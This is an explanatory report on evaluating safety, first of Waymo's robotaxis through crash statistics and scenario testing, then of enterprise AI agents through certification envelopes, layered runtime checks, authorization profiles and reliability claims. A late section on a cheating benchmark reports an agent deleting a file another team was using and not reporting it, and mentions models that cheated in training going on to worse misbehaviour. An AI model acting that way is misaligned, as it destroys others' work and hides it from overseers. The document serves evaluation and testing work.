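By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. A crash counts if anyone involved reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

The human figure comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo uses only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo also adjusts the human rate upwards. If the adjustment amounts to dividing by 0.68, the human rate without it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%.

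Waymo's crash rate counts its vehicles involved in crashes, so the benchmark also has to count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, with a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. The method divides the city into small areas and calculates

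benchmark = sum over areas of (area's share of Waymo's miles) × (human crash rate in that area)

This is the weighted sum from the first section, using human crash rates for each type of area and Waymo's mix of driving. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five, the rate people would have with that mix. If the fleet has two crashes per million miles, its rate is 60% lower than the benchmark, but only 33% lower than the unadjusted human average.

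The main comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that people do only 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., but their crash rates in those hours are two to six times the average. Even at five times the average, those hours would account for only 7.5% of crashes, so a daily average hardly reflects them. But the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo's cars as for people.

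In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used traffic data to match a human benchmark to where and when Waymo's cars drive. People driving in those conditions would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average human crash rate, depending on the type of crash. Against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with a 95% interval of 77% to 88%.

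### Results by city and type of crash

Waymo's results for injury crashes per million miles differ considerably between cities:

| | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
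| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Most of the variation comes from the human drivers. Their highest crash rate is 3.4 times their lowest, compared with 1.7 times for Waymo. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Excluding San Francisco lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 73%. Results from similar cities are therefore a better guide than the total to how robotaxis would perform in a particular city.

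The type of crash matters even more. Over these miles, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For crashes with pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7, and for front-to-rear crashes, 169 and 88.

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human total, even though Waymo's rate of these crashes is 48% lower than the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of what remains. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so their share is larger. In many of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but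 other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

The IIHS article is based on that study, which independently checks Waymo's analysis, although the researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage. It covers about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. The researchers read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation. By this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

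The IIHS results for individual cities are less consistent with Waymo's. IIHS reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, the city where Waymo reports its largest reduction. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Unlike Waymo's figures, the IIHS figures include crashes without injuries. IIHS also used human rates for whole urban areas, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busier streets where its cars do most of their driving. This difference in benchmarks could explain much of the gap in San Francisco.

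Crash-reporting rules can also change what counts as a failure. In June 2025, US regulators stopped requiring companies to report every minor scrape, but kept stricter rules for some kinds of minor crashes than for others. Waymo (2025) then dropped its broadest comparison, which included crashes with any property damage, because no data on human drivers followed the same rules.

### The freeway bar

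On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

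Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and paused freeway rides after its cars entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). After the November order, it stopped freeway driving nationwide. Until then, it had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

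Waymo also issued a new recall over entries into closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that 11 such entries led to the recall. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

The 82% reduction and the freeway bar are compatible because they concern different roads and different outcomes. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything has done something dangerous, but it hasn't had an injury crash.

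Waymo's overall injury crash rate would barely have changed even if the comparison had included freeways and some of the construction-zone entries had injured people. By the zero-failure rule from the previous section, 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. At that rate, 11 entries would cause 2.6 collisions on average. If every collision injured someone, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, even though construction workers would face a 24% chance of a collision each time a car drove in.

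How bad 11 entries are depends on how many closures the cars met. Eleven in 50 would mean the cars often can't recognise a closed lane. A rate of 11 in 50,000 would be low, though perhaps still too high where people are working on foot.

The DMV removed freeways from the permitted ODD without needing a precise rate, and left surface streets, where Waymo has much better evidence. It also said that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May. Waymo will stay barred from freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problem.

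### Why mileage alone is too slow

Could Waymo simply drive until the evidence was good enough? Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to go to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. People in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule gives

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

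without a death, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

In 2016 this was a strong argument that companies needed other evidence before putting driverless cars on the road. It still applies, even though Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles. Those miles cover several years and many versions of the software, and Waymo says they are too few for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

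Matching the benchmark to local conditions can make the test even longer. According to Waymo, the national average overstates the risk of a fatal crash on Boston's surface streets about threefold. To show that it matches human drivers there, a fleet would need roughly three times as many miles without a death, or about 800 million.

### Testing one scenario at a time

Scenario-based testing replaces most of the uneventful miles with the situations that matter. A scenario specifies a situation's starting conditions and events, and engineers describe it at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses words, such as "another car cuts in ahead on a freeway". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 40 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 20 km/h, so that a tester can run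 it.

ISO 34502, the international standard for evaluating the safety of driverless cars in specific scenarios, organises the search for dangerous ones by driving task. Low sun can hide a cone from the car's cameras, another driver can cut in, and an icy road can keep the car from braking as planned. Evaluators check whether the car avoids crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

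To turn test results into a crash rate, a tester needs to know how often each scenario occurs:

crashes per million miles = sum over scenarios of (times met per million miles) × (chance of a crash each time)

With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Scenario | Times met per million miles | Chance of an injury crash | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.20 |
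| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 50 | 0.4% | 0.20 |
| Closed lane with workers | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.45 |

Closed lanes seem like a minor risk because the car seldom encounters them. If the operator moves to a region with ten times as many closures, they add 0.50 crashes instead of 0.05, and the total doubles to 0.90 with no change in the software.

Staging lane closures on a track or in a simulator is also far quicker than waiting for them on the road. To show that the car crashes in fewer than 1% of closures, a tester needs about 300 runs without a crash. Encountering that many closures on the road would take 300 million miles of driving, at one closure per million miles.

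The same calculation applies inside a logical scenario. Suppose the chance of a crash when another car cuts in depends on the gap:

| Gap | Share of cut-ins | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 metres | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 19% | 0.01% |
| Over 30 metres | 80% | almost none |

The weighted average crash rate is 0.01%, and about four fifths of it comes from the 1% of cut-ins with the smallest gaps. A tester should run most tests at small gaps, where most crashes happen, and then weight each band's crash rate by its share of cut-ins in real traffic. Running equal numbers of tests in each band and taking the plain average would give 0.27%, which is 27 times too high.

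Waymo used a version of this approach when it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

### What the United Nations rules require

Regulators already use scenarios to assess automated cars. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, and its scenarios include another car cutting in, braking hard, or moving out of the lane and revealing an obstacle. A model of a competent and careful driver helps determine which of the resulting crashes the automated car should have avoided.

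In January 2026 a UN working party approved drafts of wider rules for automated driving systems and sent them to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote planned for June. Under the drafts, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. The evidence includes tests on tracks and public roads, and simulations if the manufacturer can show they are credible. An auditor examines how the manufacturer manages safety. After its cars go on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and reporting incidents.

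A fleet's average crash rate would therefore be only part of the evidence. Monitoring matters because it can catch problems that earlier tests missed, such as driverless cars entering closed lanes in California.

### Missing scenarios and doubtful simulations

The calculated crash rate is a sum over listed scenarios, so a scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to it, however dangerous it is. Waymo's Chandler study, for example, used crashes that people had been in, which meant it couldn't reveal a situation that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

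Driving logs can help estimate how often a fleet will meet types of events it hasn't seen before. In the Good–Turing method, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of events. If a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events and 20 of them are the only ones of their type, the next unusual event has about a 0.2% chance of being a new type. This assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions. The estimate also doesn't account for how dangerous the new events will be, so it can't put a limit on the harm they cause.

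A crash rate calculated from simulations may also be wrong, because a simulated car may see every cone while a real one misses some in glare. Testers can run some of the same concrete scenarios on a track, compare the results and correct the calculated rate, as they would for an imperfect oracle. But the correction may not hold for scenarios they never ran on the track, including those too dangerous to stage with real people.

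Developers also like to report coverage, the share of listed conditions or scenarios they have tested. High coverage shows that they tested widely, but it is poor evidence of a low failure rate. One successful run of a scenario rules out only failure rates above 95%. A team's car can therefore pass all 1,000 scenarios once each, and the team will still know very little about how the car will handle a closed lane.

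Coverage of combinations has gaps as well. Suppose a team wants to test day and night, rain and dry weather, and roads with and without roadworks. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of these conditions:

| Test | Light | Weather | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night | Rain | No |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Yes |
| 3 | Day | Rain | Yes |
| 4 | Day | Dry | No |

None of the four has roadworks on a rainy night, which may well be the hardest combination. Wiesbrock objects that such test sets also ignore how often each combination occurs, and makes a similar complaint about measures that count how many parts of a neural network the tests activate. These measures can point to faults in the network but don't show how often it will fail in use.

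## Scenario-based certification of business agents

A robotaxi's developers can list the roads, weather and hours in which it may drive. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose language model, because people can use one model to draft contracts, sort patients and screen bank customers. In 2023 Khlaaf proposed that anyone assessing the risk of such a system should first give it an operational design domain (ODD) as well. Her version has five categories:

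- application, such as finance, health or law
- users and agents, including the people whose data the system processes and the reviewers who are supposed to catch its mistakes
- vector, the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability or race
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a stated domain, because each application brings its own risks and there are too many applications to cover. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. Assessors would likewise repeat the work for each intended use, because an error such as a wrong drug dose can have much worse consequences in a clinic than in a pub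 quiz.

The main entries in Khlaaf's lists are 17 applications, eight kinds of user, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which make about 109,000 combinations. A single application has about 6,400, and an assessor who knows the product can quickly dismiss most of them.

For each hazard, the assessor records what triggers it, which of the five categories it falls into, how severe it is and how likely it is. An average error rate could easily hide the hazard in one of Khlaaf's examples, where a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data included too few images of them.

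Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to later research. In one of her examples, the label "occasional" covers anything from 0.1% to 10%, so a failure could become almost a hundred times more likely without changing its label. Her categories also differ from a car's ODD, because a car can stay out of snow but a medical system can't avoid patients of a certain age or race. The categories are more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits that software could enforce.

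### An envelope for one agent

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose limits that software could check. Their "Agent Operational Envelope" has five parts, which they illustrate with an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial company:

| Part | Money-laundering analyst |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag suspicious activity, report large cash transactions, file suspicious-activity reports, escalate to a person; no approving loans or making trades |
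| Subject scope | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions |
| Invariants, which must always hold | Never tell customers about a suspicious-activity report on them; always verify identity before accessing an account |
| Governing rules | Federal regulations and regulators' guidance |
| Autonomy level | Acts alone within its limits and escalates when uncertain |

There are four autonomy levels. At the lowest, the agent only makes suggestions, and at the next it proposes a plan for a person to approve. The analyst is at the third. At the highest, the agent acts alone and reports afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level.

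A run complies with the envelope only if every step does. If the analyst files the right report and then mentions it to the customer, the run fails. This criterion is stricter than the end-state checks in many benchmarks.

The limits and the test scenarios come from the same ontology, a structured, machine-readable description of an industry's roles, rules and business measures. If its writers leave out a regulation, that regulation will be missing from both the limits and the tests, and the agent can pass without anyone noticing the gap. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge this risk.

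### From rules to a verdict

The proposed generator works through the ontology in five steps:

1. For each rule, it writes a case in which the agent should apply the rule and a case in which the agent should detect and reject a violation.
2. If the rule contains a number, it adds cases just below and just above that number.
3. For each business measure, it writes a case in which the agent has to calculate or interpret the measure.
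4. For each permitted action, it writes attacks, such as hidden instructions or pressure to skip a check.
5. It removes duplicates.

For example, the analyst must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The generator could produce a $9,999 deposit, which needs no report, and a $10,001 deposit, which does. A careful tester would add a deposit of exactly $10,000, because an agent that confuses "more than" with "at least" would handle the other two correctly. Tuan and Sanyal have not yet automated all of this, and their current software uses templates and manual editing.

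A language model then judges whether the agent passed each scenario, and the overall pass rate determines the verdict:

| Pass rate | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | The company can deploy the agent |
| 80% to 95% | Conditional | An authorised person has to review it first |
| Below 80% | Rejected | Software blocks deployment |

The agent also gets a "Trust Certificate", which contains the envelope, the scenarios and their results, the verdict and the date. A digital signature links the certificate to one version of the code, the model and the ontology. The certificate lapses if any of these changes or if it gets too old.

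This expiry rule improves on a published error rate, but a company may not know when its model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside suppliers can update a model without notice. A company that relies on such a supplier needs a contract that fixes the model version, or at least requires notice of updates.

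### The names that a bank's agent missed

Tuan and Sanyal tried an agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it processed cases without making the bank's actual decisions. It handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a wrongly configured rule for converting names dropped the accents and other marks on Vietnamese letters. Under Vietnamese law, the bank is liable for such a miss, not the company that supplied the agent.

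If the agent handled 29 cases in total and got 27 right, its success rate was 93%. But for sanctions screening, the bank needs to know what share of listed people the agent misses. If the two cases it got wrong were the only ones involving listed people, it missed 100% of them.

Tuan and Sanyal write that their deployment gate, the software that blocks unapproved agents, flagged the faulty rule. They don't describe the scenario that exposed it, and elsewhere they call the gate a proposed design. A generator that works from regulations could easily miss this kind of fault. Given a rule that banks must screen customers, it would create one test customer who is on the list and one who isn't, but neither would need a name with diacritics.

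An agent may be approved even when a scenario exposes the fault. Suppose 4 of 100 scenarios involve such names, and the agent fails those four and passes the rest. Its pass rate is 96%, so it is approved. A bank could prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each rule, or by making some failures disqualifying.

Short tests also make the verdict depend partly on luck. The test suites in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot had 30 scenarios each, so an agent would need to pass at least 29 to meet the 95% cut-off for approval. If scenarios are independent, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% has an 18% chance of approval, and one with a true pass rate of 97% has a 23% chance of falling short. Tuan and Sanyal describe the 95% and 80% cut-offs as illustrative and have not compared them with incidents in use.

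### What the pilot found

The pilot compared test scenarios that a language model wrote from four different inputs: only the agent's role and industry, a grid of five invented user types ("personas") and six kinds of scenario, eight text extracts from the ontology, and the structured ontology itself.

Tuan and Sanyal tried each method in five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each setting they compiled 25 regulatory requirements and designed five faults to put into an agent's instructions, such as a wrong limit for overdue loans. Each of the four methods produced three suites of 30 scenarios per setting, for a total of 1,800 scenarios.

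| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Faults the scenarios should reveal | Faults revealed when an agent ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Personas | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for personas. This difference remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each comparison when researchers make several, because each extra comparison makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. The structured ontology's leads over the other two methods were not significant after the correction. The pilot is therefore good evidence against relying on personas to cover regulations, but it doesn't establish that a structured ontology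 works better than pasted extracts, or even than naming the agent's role and industry.

The benefit also varied between settings. In US healthcare, the structured ontology covered 59% of the requirements, compared with 31% for the role and industry alone. In US financial technology, the setting of the money-laundering analyst, the ontology covered 39% and the role and industry alone covered 40%.

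Tuan and Sanyal repeated the experiment with two more models writing the scenarios, which brought the total to 5,400. The last column gives the share of faults that the structured-ontology scenarios revealed when an agent ran them.

| Model writing the scenarios | Coverage, personas | Coverage, structured ontology | Faults revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.1% | 48.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.1% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
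| Qwen 2.5 72B | 15.7% | 30.1% | 56.0% |

The lead over personas held with all three models. But the model with the highest coverage revealed the fewest faults, and the one with the lowest revealed the most. Three models and 25 faults are too few to establish a pattern, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a suite covering more rules will catch more mistakes.

### Why coverage can't stand in for a failure rate

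Even the best method left about 65 of 125 requirements untested in an average suite. Tuan and Sanyal require 95% coverage for a certificate, and no suite came close. The pilot understates what the method could do, because the researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's rules from the model to check that it wasn't just repeating them.

Writing more scenarios in the same way may not close the gap in coverage. In Vietnamese banking, a single structured-ontology suite covered an average of 49% of the 25 requirements, and all three together covered 14, or 56%. The suites based on extracts covered 15, including customer identity checks, which the structured-ontology suites missed. Combining the two methods would have covered 18, or 72%.

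A requirement counts as covered if at least one scenario tests it, whether or not the agent passes. As with driving scenarios, full coverage would therefore leave the failure rate unknown.

The scenarios also come with no information about how often they occur. The table shows results for two invented agents, E and F, on a suite with equal numbers of three kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Share of scenarios | Share of real work | E's failure rate | F's failure rate |
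|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One third | 98% | 1% | 3% |
| Violation | One third | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Close to a threshold | One third | 1% | 25% | 3% |
| All scenarios | | | 10% | 3% |
| All real work | | | 1.3% | 3% |

F passes 97% of the scenarios and is approved. E passes 90% and gets a conditional verdict, although it would fail less than half as often as F in real work. E might still be the worse choice, because it misses slightly more violations, and missed violations may do the most harm. The bank can judge this only if it sees the separate rates.

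A certification suite of this kind is a form of debug testing, which is designed to find faults, so its pass rate doesn't predict how often the agent will fail in use. A bank could estimate that rate by weighting the scenario results in the certificate by how often each situation arises in its own business, but 30 scenarios spread over 25 requirements give it only one or two trials per requirement, too few for a reliable estimate.

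The grading is another weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every scenario, including those it had written, and may have favoured its own work. Nobody has checked its verdicts against those of human experts. The same author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, so the two may share blind spots. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge these problems and plan to bring in outside experts and other judges.

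They also propose a stricter method, which they have not tested, that would produce a conditional failure rate. An assessor would choose one rule and a maximum run length, then estimate the probability that the agent keeps the rule throughout. By the zero-failure rule, showing that an agent breaks a requirement in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without a failure. Testing all 125 requirements this way would take about 37,500 runs, which is feasible for software but expensive if people have to check the results.

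### Guarantees that lapse outside the domain

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, put the stated domain to work while the agent is running. They propose three layers of checks:

- The user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's instructions, permissions and policies before the agent observes its surroundings.
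- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD and decides how much autonomy to allow.
- The functional layer monitors and corrects actions as they happen.

The example is a care robot instructed to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer would reject a plan to enter during rest periods. The operational layer cancels the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

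Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the layer meets its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. When conditions leave the operational design domain (ODD), the later guarantees no longer hold. The operational layer then has to restrict the plan, hand control to a person or bring the robot to a safe state.

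The chance that all three guarantees hold is

P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Someone who knew only the three separate failure rates, which the paper sets at 5%, 10% and 8%, could be sure only that it is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.77.

None of these figures was measured on the robot, and they are inconsistent. The paper also calculates the same probability from the overlaps between the layers' failures and gets 0.826 instead of 0.857, although both methods are supposed to be exact. A formula that the paper presents as an improved lower bound gives 0.830, which is above 0.826 because the formula leaves out a correction for all three layers failing together. A developer shouldn't use that bound, but the formula for multiplying the probabilities is sound.

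The real probabilities would be hard to measure because the steps in a run depend on one another and layers that use the same language model can fail together. A new model would also require new estimates for every layer. Bensalem and colleagues treat these problems as unsolved.

Ideally, a small departure from the operational design domain (ODD) would weaken a guarantee a little instead of cancelling it. This requires a measure of how far a situation is from the tested ones. Engineers can measure a robot's excess speed, but there is no agreed way to measure how far an unusual customer request is from an ordinary one.

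A separate check on the domain's boundary still seems worthwhile. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which language models failed to recognise about 12% of requests outside their domain, and 71% when the requests had been altered to fool them. For the Vietnamese bank, a simple program could have held back any name with diacritics until someone had tested such names, but only if somebody had thought to include name format in the domain's definition.

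The paper's claim that three layers are "structurally required" is less convincing for business agents. It relies on information arriving in stages, with instructions first, then observations of the world, then the movements themselves. This sequence fits a robot with a fixed plan well, but an agent that reads a customer's record, acts, and then reads another record needs repeated checks. The paper also counts a single program that makes the three checks in sequence as a hidden three-layer design, which makes the claim hard to refute.

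### A written authorization for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, approaches the problem from the management side. It introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a record of what one agent may do in one workflow. A company that uses the same agent in two workflows needs two profiles. Each has seven sections:

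| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its limits and the person responsible |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries |
| C. Authority | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints for those with serious consequences |
| D. Controls | The software that enforces the limits |
| E. Evidence | Tests the agent must pass before release and before it gets more authority |
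| F. Monitoring | Incidents, changes in behaviour and a log of updates |
| G. Sign-offs | Approvals, review dates and events that require a new approval |

Section C might permit the money-laundering analyst to flag a transaction, require a person's approval before it freezes an account, and prohibit it from telling the customer about a report. Section D would have to name the software that enforces each limit, because an agent can easily disregard an instruction in its prompt.

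Under the profile, when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do, so an agent that can't file reports can't get another agent to file them. But the World Economic Forum warns that a group of individually certified agents can still break a policy together, so it treats the whole group as one system for authorization.

Human reviewers get tired, and an agent may act faster than they can check. The World Economic Forum recommends rotating reviewers, focusing them on actions with serious consequences, and testing them with cases whose right answers are known. Those tests could also measure the share of an agent's mistakes that its reviewers catch, a figure most companies lack.

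The three designs fill different gaps:

| | Operational envelope | Three-layer contracts | Authorization profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | One pass rate, with cut-offs at 95% and 80% | A probability for each layer, not yet measured | Chosen by the company |
| How often each kind of request occurs | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| What ends the approval | A new version of the code, model or ontology, or old age | Conditions outside the domain; a new model needs new estimates | A change in scope, tools, authority or risk, an incident, or a failed review |

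The authorization profile is the most practical for a company today, because it assigns responsibility and includes a procedure for changes. But the company has to choose its own test thresholds, and it could fill in section E with a single pass rate. It would do better to enter the failure rate for each kind of request, the number of trials, and how often that kind occurs.

### A cheating rate averaged over 25 scenarios

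Scenario tests are also useful for comparing models before a company builds anything. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, where the task was to free up space in a shared file store, an agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

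Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This gap is a good reason to prefer the first model where cheating would be harmful. But the rates don't show how often a model would cheat in any particular job, because the scenarios aren't a sample of one company's work. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it harder for buyers to judge how closely the items resemble their own tasks.

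*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks may be a warning about more important ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) offers some support, describing Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But measuring the risk in important tasks still requires testing on those tasks.

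The tracker's headline figure for each model is an average over the 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, could have never cheated in as many as nine scenarios.

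A company that wants an agent to manage shared files therefore needs the agent's result on the file-deletion scenario, based on more than five runs. An agent that cheats in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of completing five runs without cheating.

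## A reliability claim for one customer-support service

A company that has chosen a model still has to decide whether the finished service is good enough for its own customers. Zhao proposes that the company base this decision on a reliability claim about specified users under specified conditions, and gives a billing assistant as an example. The assistant reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions, and can recommend passing a case to staff. It can't change accounts. The company accepts the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%.

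The 2.5% is an invented figure. An assistant that could issue refunds unsupervised would need a stricter limit.

### What the claim specifies

The claim covers customers whose requests match a stated operational profile. A company with different customers can't reuse the result, even if it runs the same assistant.

The unit is one billing-dispute conversation, which starts with a new request and ends with an answer, a handover to staff, the customer giving up, or a turn limit. The company decides in advance how to score each ending. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example of a report that mixes two units. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported four that drew at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The failure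 rate is 1.2% of prompts, but it could be from 0.2% to 1.2% of responses, which are what users receive.

Only failures at severity 3 or above count. In Zhao's example, these include materially wrong billing advice, revealing private account information, and telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. An awkward phrase would score below 3. Graders need worked examples of each level, or they will disagree about which failures count.

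The service version includes everything that can change the answers: the model, its instructions and settings, the document search, filters, permissions, and request routing. The grading rules and the judge have their own version numbers, because a stricter rule can raise the measured failure rate of an unchanged service.

Finally, the claim has a review date and a list of changes that require earlier reassessment, including changes to the service, the customers, the mix of requests, the grading rules or the judge.

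The company bases its decision on the upper bound, not the estimate. Zhao imagines a test that gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, roughly what 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would give. The company can't accept the assistant on this evidence because the bound is above the 2.5% limit, although the true rate may well be below it. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,450 conversations in total to bring the bound under the limit.

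### How many conversations are enough

Zhao doesn't calculate a sample size. Assume for now that the conversations are independent and representative and that the judge is perfect. By the zero-failure rule, the company needs the smallest *n* for which

0.975ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is 119. If one failure occurs, the company has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

0.975ⁿ + *n* × 0.025 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

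This gives 188. The table also shows how often a good service would pass each test.

| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 308 | 63% | 93% |

A company has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 119 conversations, sees one failure, and carries on to 188. A service that fails on exactly 2.5% of conversations then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

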